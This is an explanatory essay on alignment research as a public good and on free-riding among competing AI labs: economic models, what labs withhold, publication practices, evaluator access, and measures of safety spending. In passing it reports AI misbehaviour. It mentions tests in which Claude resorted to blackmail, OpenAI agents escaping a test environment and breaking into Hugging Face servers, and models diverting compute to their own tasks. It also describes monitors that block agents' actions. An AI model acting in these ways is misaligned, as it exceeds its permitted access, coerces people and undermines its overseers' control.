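# Alignment research as a public good and free-riding among competing AI labs

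## What does it mean to call alignment research a public good?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. It includes methods for training models to follow instructions, tools for examining what happens inside them, and tests meant to catch them deceiving the people who oversee them. Academics, nonprofit groups and frontier labs all do some of this work. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI not far behind. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computer chips.

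Calling alignment research a public good means claiming that one lab can use its results without leaving less for the others, and that nobody can keep the others from using them. If that is right, every lab gains from the research no matter who pays for it, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A good can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, which gives four classes.

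| | Excludable | Nonexcludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an hour of computing time on AI chips | Common good: a public set of test questions that wears out with use |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: a safety-testing tool that a few labs share and withhold from everyone else | Public good: a published method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests |

The test questions are the least obvious entry. Anyone can download them, but each developer that tunes its models to them or posts the answers online makes the scores less informative for everyone else.

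The modern theory of public goods goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper on what he called "collective consumption goods" (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). For an ordinary good, the total supply is the sum of what each person consumes, so *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. For a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole supply, so *X* = *x*ᵢ for every person *i*. The value of one more unit is therefore the sum of its value to each user, and a society should keep producing until that sum falls to the cost of the next unit.

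Samuelson's definition rests on rivalry alone. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits the definition based on both rivalry and excludability to Richard Musgrave, who first used it in 1969; the four-way table followed in a 1973 textbook. Musgrave had described the problem with such goods in a 1939 footnote. When many people pay for a common service, one person can pay less and keep the benefit, because the supply hardly changes. If everyone reasons that way, the service shrinks. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964.

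Suppose a research project costs $10 million and its results are worth $6 million to each of five labs. Together they would gain $30 million, so the project is worth doing, but no lab will pay for it alone. If all five split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and comes out $4 million ahead. But a lab that expects the other four to fund the project anyway can do better by free-riding, which means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. That lab pays nothing and gains the full $6 million.

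Every unit of a pure public good is equally available to everyone, and adding another user costs nothing. Few real goods meet this definition, which Buchanan called "highly restrictive" in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*. A published alignment method comes fairly close, though a lab must still spend money to adapt it. Labs can also hold back more of some kinds of results than others.

### Knowledge, application and outcome

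The claim that AI safety is a public good can refer to three things. The first is safety knowledge, such as a finding, a method, a dataset, or a warning that some technique fails. The second is application, the work of making a method work on a particular model. The third is the outcome that no AI system causes a catastrophe. A lab can free-ride on each in a different way.

A model of computer security by the economist Hal Varian helps to show how. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, supposed that each party *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs *c*ᵢ per unit, and receives a value *v*ᵢ if the system works. With two parties, the expected payoff to each is

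*P*(*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂))·*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the rule that combines the efforts. *F* can be their sum (total effort), the larger of the two (best shot) or the smaller (weakest link). A city wall illustrates the difference. Its strength may depend on all the builders' labour added together, or on its lowest point; and if the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

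Knowledge is like a best-shot good when one breakthrough would solve a problem, and like a total-effort good when many small results add up. Nobody knows which kind of research alignment will mostly need, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) leaves open the future mix of incremental and exploratory work. Varian found that in both cases the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work, while the others free-ride by waiting for its discoveries. That party also does too little, because it stops when its own gain from a little more effort equals the cost, *v*₁*P*′ = *c*₁. The two parties' joint interest would be best served if it continued until (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′ = *c*₁.

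Applying alignment research is much closer to a private good. It takes engineers' time, computing power and weeks before a launch, and one lab's work does not fix another's product. The training that Anthropic gives its Claude models, for example, does not change how Meta's models behave. But a lab can still skimp on its own precautions while benefiting from a world that a rival's care has made safer. Customers' demand for reliable products discourages this, so the temptation to skimp is greatest for precautions that mostly benefit people outside the lab.

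Avoiding catastrophe, the outcome alignment research aims for, fits the textbook definition of a public good best, because every lab benefits from it, including labs that did nothing to bring it about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. The firms risk disaster whenever their AI capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which represents such things as the state of alignment research. The threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so neither has to pay for the research. But if risk grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. A free and growing supply of safety knowledge therefore does not guarantee that the firms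 avoid disaster.

If the outcome depends on the least careful lab, Varian's weakest-link rule applies. No lab then gains by taking more care than the least careful one, so labs match each other, and many levels of care can be stable, including very low ones. If the labs are identical, the stable level that is best for each is also best for the group. Labs would then settle on a lower level more because they fear that others will be careless than because they want to shirk. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that voluntary supply falls short of the efficient level by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this.

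On that reasoning, free-riding should be worst for breakthroughs and mildest for avoiding catastrophe, but this may understate the problem for catastrophe. Labs are not identical, and in Varian's model the party with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level of effort for all. Even the level of effort that is best for the labs jointly ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The risk also may not follow the weakest-link rule very closely. Suppose five labs each have an independent 99 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is about 95 percent, and if one lab's chance drops to 90 percent, the joint chance falls to about 86 percent. The careless lab does the most damage, but if any of the other four takes more care, all five benefit and only that one pays, so the ordinary temptation to shirk remains.

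### How the idea entered AI policy

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, made an early and detailed version of the argument without using the term "public good". It described a collective action problem, in which every party would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Testing a system, delaying its release or abandoning an unsafe project takes time and money. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its position by cutting back on these precautions, which gives its rivals reason to do the same. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with riskier systems.

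Their condition for a company to cooperate is simple. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other company's cooperating. It should cooperate when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Each of the five letters gives a way to make cooperation likelier. Companies can trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from joint restraint (*a*), lose less when a rival lets them down (*b*), gain less from letting a rival down (*c*), or have more to fear from a race without restraint (*d*). Among the remedies the three proposed was joint research on safety problems, within the limits of antitrust law, since a shared solution makes it cheaper to be careful.

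This is mainly an argument about application. Askell and colleagues noted that latecomers to a market can free-ride on the front-runner's research and development, which weakens the advantage of being first and so reduces the pressure to cut corners. They did not claim to know how strong that advantage is in AI. To study a pessimistic case, they assumed that it was at least moderate and that companies cared only about profit.

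In alignment research, the term "public good" was first applied to data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic titled a section "Alignment Data as a Public Good". They planned to release their records of which model answers people preferred, and warned that overall safety could suffer if alignment became bound up with "commercial moats", advantages that a company protects from its rivals. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applied the term to the safety of AI systems itself, because people can benefit from a system's safe operation without paying for it. Developers could then be expected to free-ride on one another's safety-enhancing data. The paper adds that this depends on how safety affects consumers' behaviour. If buyers reward a safer product, its maker has a reason to pay for the data.

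In 2024 the idea reached international diplomacy. A Chinese report titled "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" was presented in Shanghai that July, and in September prominent scientists from China and the West, meeting in Venice, called on the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) compared these statements with two others and found that they applied the label to quite different things: safety protocols in the Venice statement, the capacity to govern AI in the Shanghai report, and scientific understanding in one of the others.

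In their own account, the inputs to safety work (computing power, money and skilled people) are rival and excludable, while the resulting knowledge often has the character of a public good. Markets may supply too little of this knowledge because others share the benefits while the company that does the work bears the costs. They also sorted safety work by the rules Varian used. Fundamental advances, such as in mathematically proving properties of a system, are best-shot goods. Basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI is a weakest-link good, and shared assessment standards depend on the sum of everyone's contributions.

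Blomquist and colleagues recommended no particular policy, and several of their points count against the label. Calling safety everybody's responsibility may place too little responsibility on the leading developers. Companies that have to pay for advances and then share them may invest less, which would make the free-rider problem worse. Safety work is also often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, so sharing a method can strengthen a competitor. Their weakest claim is that safety knowledge is nonexcludable. They granted that intellectual property can restrict it for a time, but expected it to influence practice across the field eventually, citing a tradition of open papers and open-source code. But a company under commercial pressure can stop following that tradition.

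Other writers soon stated the free-riding claim with less hedging. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), free-rider incentives lead to systematic underinvestment in safety even when all parties recognise the collective benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a related reason for underinvestment, which is that many of the harms fall on third parties. This problem would remain even if no lab could use another's research.

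### More labs: more shirking or more users?

If alignment research is a public good, the number of labs ought to matter, but the theory supports two opposed predictions about how.

Free-riding gets worse as the number of labs grows. In the made-up case above, each of five labs captures a fifth of what the project is worth to the industry. With ten labs, each captures a tenth and can wait for nine others to do the work. Rivalry may add to the effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

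The other prediction is based on nonrivalry. The project costs $10 million whether five labs or ten use the results, but doubling the number of labs doubles the value of the research. A new lab with no alignment team can use published methods from its first day, so each result protects more systems.

In Varian's total-effort case with identical parties, adding more parties leaves their combined effort unchanged but raises the amount that would be best for the group. Ten labs would together do no more alignment research than five, though twice as many would use it. Where the work is easier for some parties than for others, a larger group is more likely to include one that can do it easily, which helps when efforts add up. But when the least careful party decides the result, a larger group does worse because it is more likely to include one that finds care difficult. As the number of labs grows,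 safety knowledge could therefore improve while the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gets worse.

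## Which safety results can a lab keep to itself?

Both predictions about the number of labs assume that rivals can obtain one another's results. If a lab keeps a safety method secret, nobody can free-ride on it, and it protects only that lab's systems. Blomquist and colleagues expected safety knowledge to spread eventually, but some kinds spread much more easily than others. The table lists the outputs of alignment research from hardest to easiest to withhold.

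| Output | What a rival needs in order to copy it | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | A sentence of explanation and engineers to try it | Conversation, staff moves, visible changes in a product |
| Paper | The text, computing power and whatever details the paper omits | Publication, or drafts that circulate earlier |
| Code and test suites | A download | The lab's own release |
| Behaviour specification | The text, and training to make a model follow it | Publication; users can also infer rules from a model's answers |
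| Training data | The files, or enough of the model's answers to imitate | Release, contractors, mass querying of the model |
| Model internals | The model's weights | Open release or theft |
| Tuning know-how | People who have done the work, or many failed attempts | Staff moves and informal talk |
| Findings about unreleased models | The lab's records, or access to the model | The lab's own reports, outside evaluators, whistleblowers |

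### How each kind of result gets out

An idea such as "ask people which of two answers is better, and train the model to give answers like that" is hard to keep secret, because it fits in a sentence and a researcher who hears it can try it the next day. Products also reveal ideas. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar strength, along with a description of how it had trained the model. Just knowing that an approach works helps a competitor choose which experiments to run.

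*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an unnamed former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The post suggests that this helps labs near one another but probably does little for labs in China. Labs in San Francisco may therefore learn of an idea well before labs elsewhere do.

A lab can keep a safety result to itself by not publishing a paper or releasing its code. Once it does release them, it has little control over how others use the result. Copyright lets the lab set terms for reusing its code but doesn't cover the method, so a competitor can read the paper and write its own version. Labs sometimes give up copyright too. OpenAI put its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, into the public domain in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same with its constitution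 for Claude in January 2026. A rival can copy these documents quickly but still has to train a model to act on them.

The training data for that job is easier to hold back. A rival without it can try distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to build the model Alpaca this way, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Developers' terms of service often forbid distillation, but a developer has to detect it to enforce the terms. Distillation also doesn't give the rival the tests that earlier versions failed or the developer's reasons for each correction.

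A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, stay on the lab's servers when customers use the model over the internet. Researchers need the weights to read a model's internal states, for instance to catch it deceiving people. Outsiders can do this work on models whose developers release the weights, as DeepSeek does, or by arrangement with a lab.

Tuning know-how means knowing which settings and mix of data to use, what order to do the steps in, and what went wrong before. Papers usually leave most of this out, so it spreads mainly when researchers change labs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI before they left, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024. Researchers who move can use what they remember, but their old employer keeps the code and records.

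Findings about unreleased models are the easiest to withhold because no outsider can rerun the tests. If a new training method leads a model to hide its mistakes, only the lab that trained it may know. Rivals may be about to use the same method and could badly need that warning.

### What the law protects

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, generally for 20 years from filing. In return, the owner has to disclose how the invention works, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. A lab that patented a safety method would therefore make the method public but could restrict who used it.

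Patents suit alignment methods poorly. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held, in Alice v. CLS Bank, that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because an ordinary computer carries it out. Many training methods are close to being abstract ideas in this sense. Getting a patent often takes two years or more, by which time the field may have moved on. Enforcing one is harder still, because a rival trains its models inside its own data centres and the finished models may show no trace of the method. In most countries, publishing a paper before filing also destroys the right to a patent, though American law gives inventors a year's grace. A lab that wants patents abroad therefore has a reason to delay its papers.

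An owner can also let everyone use a patented invention. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the original seat-belt patent, from Volvo's Nils Bohlin. It became free for others to use, which reportedly saved millions of lives.

Trade secret law suits the lower half of the table better. It covers information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection can last indefinitely, and the owner does not have to disclose anything. The law gives a remedy against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival that makes the same discovery independently or works it out from a lawfully obtained product. It also does not stop departing employees from using their general skills elsewhere, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements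 that bar staff from joining a competitor.

Trade secret law protects only information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a company that lets its researchers discuss confidential results freely with people at other labs weakens its claim that the results are secret.

### Methods that also improve the product

Learning from human feedback shows why it is hard to say which results a lab should share. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. The procedure can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the chatbot to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes it as an alignment technique that made chatbots possible, along with the labs' profits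 and further work on capabilities.

A lab may withhold an improvement to this procedure to avoid speeding up other developers or to keep a better product to itself. Because both motives lead to the same decision, outsiders cannot tell them apart, and the lab's own managers may not be able to either. Methods that stop a model from cheating on its tasks raise the same difficulty, since a coding assistant that really fixes the bug is both safer and easier to sell. A commenter on the post thought that a large part of the labs' safety research is on scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves), and that labs would probably not publish this work by default because it is so useful for capabilities.

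The difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research also makes remedies harder to design. According to the post, labs required by law to publish their safety research might relabel it as capabilities research or do less of it.

### Publication rules at three labs

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had become stricter about releasing research. The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a frequent need to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One unnamed researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the papers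 on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Some of the research DeepMind withheld was relevant to safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that researchers told a newspaper the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. These accounts are anonymous and mostly concern AI research in general. In the same period, DeepMind published a paper of about a hundred pages on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI, so the stricter rules did not block all safety work.

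*On closed-door AI safety research* collects statements about OpenAI from some named witnesses. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it publishes most of its research on extreme risks. The two statements are compatible because French-Owen was mainly describing work on abuse, self-harm, political bias and similar product problems. Gao added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extreme risks.

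Two more former OpenAI employees spoke anonymously. One, who had worked on policy, said the number of approvals was growing and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The other said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

The accounts of Anthropic all come from unnamed staff. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Current employees have a reason to speak well of their employer, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a written policy or a list of rejected papers would be.

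### Safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial gain. Companies that buy AI services want reliable ones, so a lab may profit from being the only one with a good method. If governments tighten the rules, a lab with private methods can comply sooner than its competitors. A lab might also hide a method that works but costs too much, because people would ask why the lab doesn't use it. A paper that reports a danger without a fix can also make the lab look bad. One commenter noted that after Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, many news articles vilified Claude, although no other company was openly publishing such research.

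More innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished work, according to the post. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model. Many improvements are pieces of engineering too small to submit to a journal, even if together they matter. Some results would help people misuse AI, such as a reliable way around the safeguards of a model already in use. Others are preliminary and might cause a false alarm. Another concern is that models trained on accounts of AI misbehaving could learn to misbehave.

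The author was confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. One reader objected that the commercial motive applies only to some of this research, because a customer has little reason to pay one supplier extra for lowering a risk that everybody shares. A lab would then gain by keeping methods that improve its product private, but gain almost nothing by withholding research that only helps to prevent catastrophes. The author replied that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. For example, a model that diverts computing power to its own tasks is an early sign of danger and also increases the customer's bill.

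Keeping safety results secret would reduce free-riding. A careless lab that could not use other labs' methods would have to hire its own safety team, and might then better understand what it was doing. But several labs would pay for the same discovery, and in the meantime some would release models that a rival's unpublished method could have made safer.

### Crash data in the self-driving car industry

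There is better evidence from self-driving cars that companies withhold safety knowledge from rivals. Records of crashes and near-crashes would help every developer, yet companies rarely share more than regulators require. To find out why, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023 who worked with such data or on the design of the cars, each from a different organisation.

Privacy and technical difficulty were minor obstacles. Most interviewees already blurred faces in their recordings, and the study suggests that privacy may be an excuse. They also agreed that sharing would be useful. One pointed out that many companies were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data over and over.

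What they feared was giving away knowledge contained in the data. The study found four kinds:

- Records show how a company defines danger. One team had learned to search for a person lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision.
- The way a company stores and labels its recordings can expose the design of its sensors and software, including prototypes that it never put on sale.
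- A collection of failures shows a competitor where the company's cars are weakest.
- The recordings may contain evidence about who was legally to blame.

The work of making raw recordings useful strengthened participants' sense of ownership. One interviewee's company had 600 or 700 people labelling data. Participants accepted that safe roads are a public good, but regarded the knowledge of how to make a car safe as their company's property. Several believed their own employer was ahead in a particular part of the work.

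Twelve interviews with people recruited through the researchers' own contacts cannot establish how common these views are. The car industry may also be an extreme case. A self-driving car company has to satisfy regulators that its cars are safe before it can sell rides, so safety know-how is closer to being the product itself than it is for a chatbot company. But an AI lab's records of its models' failures contain similar information about what the lab looks for, how its training works and where its models fail. One interviewee's company was working on a partial solution, a shared model that each company trains on its own private data, so that companies can share lessons without sharing recordings.

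### Redactions and dismissals in 2026

In 2026 AI labs began to show outsiders more of what they know about their unreleased models, under conditions that limit what rivals learn. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. METR would examine the material and publish its own conclusions.

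Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed this in practice. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and outsiders cannot check the interpretation it chose.

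In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) especially regretted the redaction of the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. He still accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

Most of this evidence concerned the speed of Anthropic's research and had little bearing on how to align a model, so the redactions shouldn't be counted as safety hoarding. They reflect a related problem, since the best evidence of a danger can also help a competitor build the dangerous thing sooner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supports this reading. It covered the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important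 to its conclusions. Labs may be more willing to disclose how their models misbehave than how quickly those models improve.

Evaluators can also disagree with a lab in public without revealing its data. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's report when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a review helps the public hold a lab to account. Competitors can learn from it how worried they should be, but very little about how to reduce the risks.

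The arrangement depends on employees being able to talk to outsiders, and a dispute at OpenAI in October put that in doubt. OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details. Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

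The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

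Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or punishing useful openness, because they don't know what the three passed on. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If staff at OpenAI or elsewhere also become warier of talking to people outside their company, sharing will fall most for tuning know-how and findings about unreleased models, which seldom leave a lab any other way.

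## How much alignment research do labs fund and publish?

Labs also keep most of their budgets private, so outsiders cannot work out what the industry spends on alignment research or compare spending across the main labs. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta give investors a single total for research and development, with no separate line for AI safety. System cards, the reports that labs release with new models, describe the tests a lab ran but not how much it spent on them. Safety frameworks, in which labs explain how they plan to manage severe risks, cover thresholds and safeguards rather than budgets.

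### Money, staff and computing power

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which required it to disclose its finances to investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and the responsible development of AI. That duty sets no minimum for safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

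Cash does not limit Anthropic. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand and had committed to about $800 billion of computing power. Chips are harder to spare, because a chip running safety experiments can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time.

The best current figure for any lab comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Safety work presumably used a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing power, which also goes to answering customers' requests. The week may also be atypical, since a large training run can start or finish partway through a week. Anthropic made the estimate itself, although it said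 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let outside evaluators check such numbers. There is no comparable current figure for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

Anthropic cautioned that the share of chips does not measure the whole effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Someone studying a finished model's internal states may need a few copies of it and a lot of time to think, while training its successor can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Safety research could therefore use six percent of the chips and a much larger share of the researchers.

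Outsiders can't check that, because there is no current, comparable count of alignment staff at the main labs. Headcounts are also becoming less informative, because a small alignment team that directs many AI agents may now run more experiments than a large team did a year ago. Anthropic estimated that Claude took the lead in about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家 reported that the company based this estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its work records, with Claude judging how much of each kind of task AI did.

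The figure also depends on what a lab counts as safety work. Anthropic runs automated monitors that check its AI agents' planned actions and block dangerous ones. In August they examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002 percent. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer. This monitoring makes Anthropic safer, but it applies known methods and produces little knowledge that another lab could use. A lab could reasonably include the chips that run such systems in its safety spending or leave them out.

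Two proposals from November 2026 would define safety research narrowly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, most work on learning from human feedback would not count as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward classifying work as capabilities research, because a company under a limit would be tempted to pass off capabilities research as safety research. Both definitions are meant to help slow AI development, and they would undercount alignment research if used to measure it.

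Better figures may be coming. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic described computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, called on all frontier labs to report regularly how they divide their chips and to let auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen suggested a report every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. They thought extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to police a slowdown, but an error of 6 percentage points would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

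### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI made the best-known commitment to fund alignment research. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Even the team did not know what the promise meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous…* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said it could mean 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the total coming in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company bought more, the team's share of the total would have shrunk even if it had received everything it was promised.

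About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker two years later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

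The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI, replied that they wanted closer testing of the models then under development. Some of the change may have been a shift from long-range research to work tied to the next product. The 1 to 2 percent figure also did not cover all of OpenAI's safety work.

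The episode is good evidence that a lab can drop a voluntary promise with little consequence, especially one too vague for outsiders to check. But it provides little evidence of free-riding. In Kahn's account, the team lost an internal competition for chips at OpenAI, and nothing suggests that managers refused its requests because they expected Anthropic or Google to do the research.

### Counting publications

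Because few budgets are available, researchers have counted papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers research that three labs listed on their own websites, with 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if the estimated probability of safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

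Contrary to the labs' reputations, Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily, while the shares of OpenAI and DeepMind had risen slightly. Finke warned that the three labs' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and that a front-page blog post is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. The fall at Anthropic might only mean that its product staff had started to write more.

Commenters on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out further problems with its count. It missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of the company's safety research appears. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that labs rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, but many still publish safety work, so published research overrepresents safety.

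A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Let *s* be the true share of safety in a lab's research, *p* the fraction of its safety work that it publishes, and *q* the fraction of its other work that it publishes. The share of safety among its publications is then

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

which is larger than *s* whenever *p* is larger than *q*. Suppose that a fifth of a lab's projects are about safety, and that it publishes half of those but only a tenth of the rest. Safety then makes up 56 percent of its publications. If the lab begins to publish a fifth of its other work, the figure drops to 38 percent, although nobody there has done any less safety research. The decline that Finke found at Anthropic could have come about in this way.

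Counts of the wider field avoid some of these problems. A dataset compiled in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 onward, except those from the last of the 2026 meetings. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share grew from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The safety category excluded papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability, but it still included much besides alignment research, such as defences against users who try to misuse a model. The largest group, with 657 papers, was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

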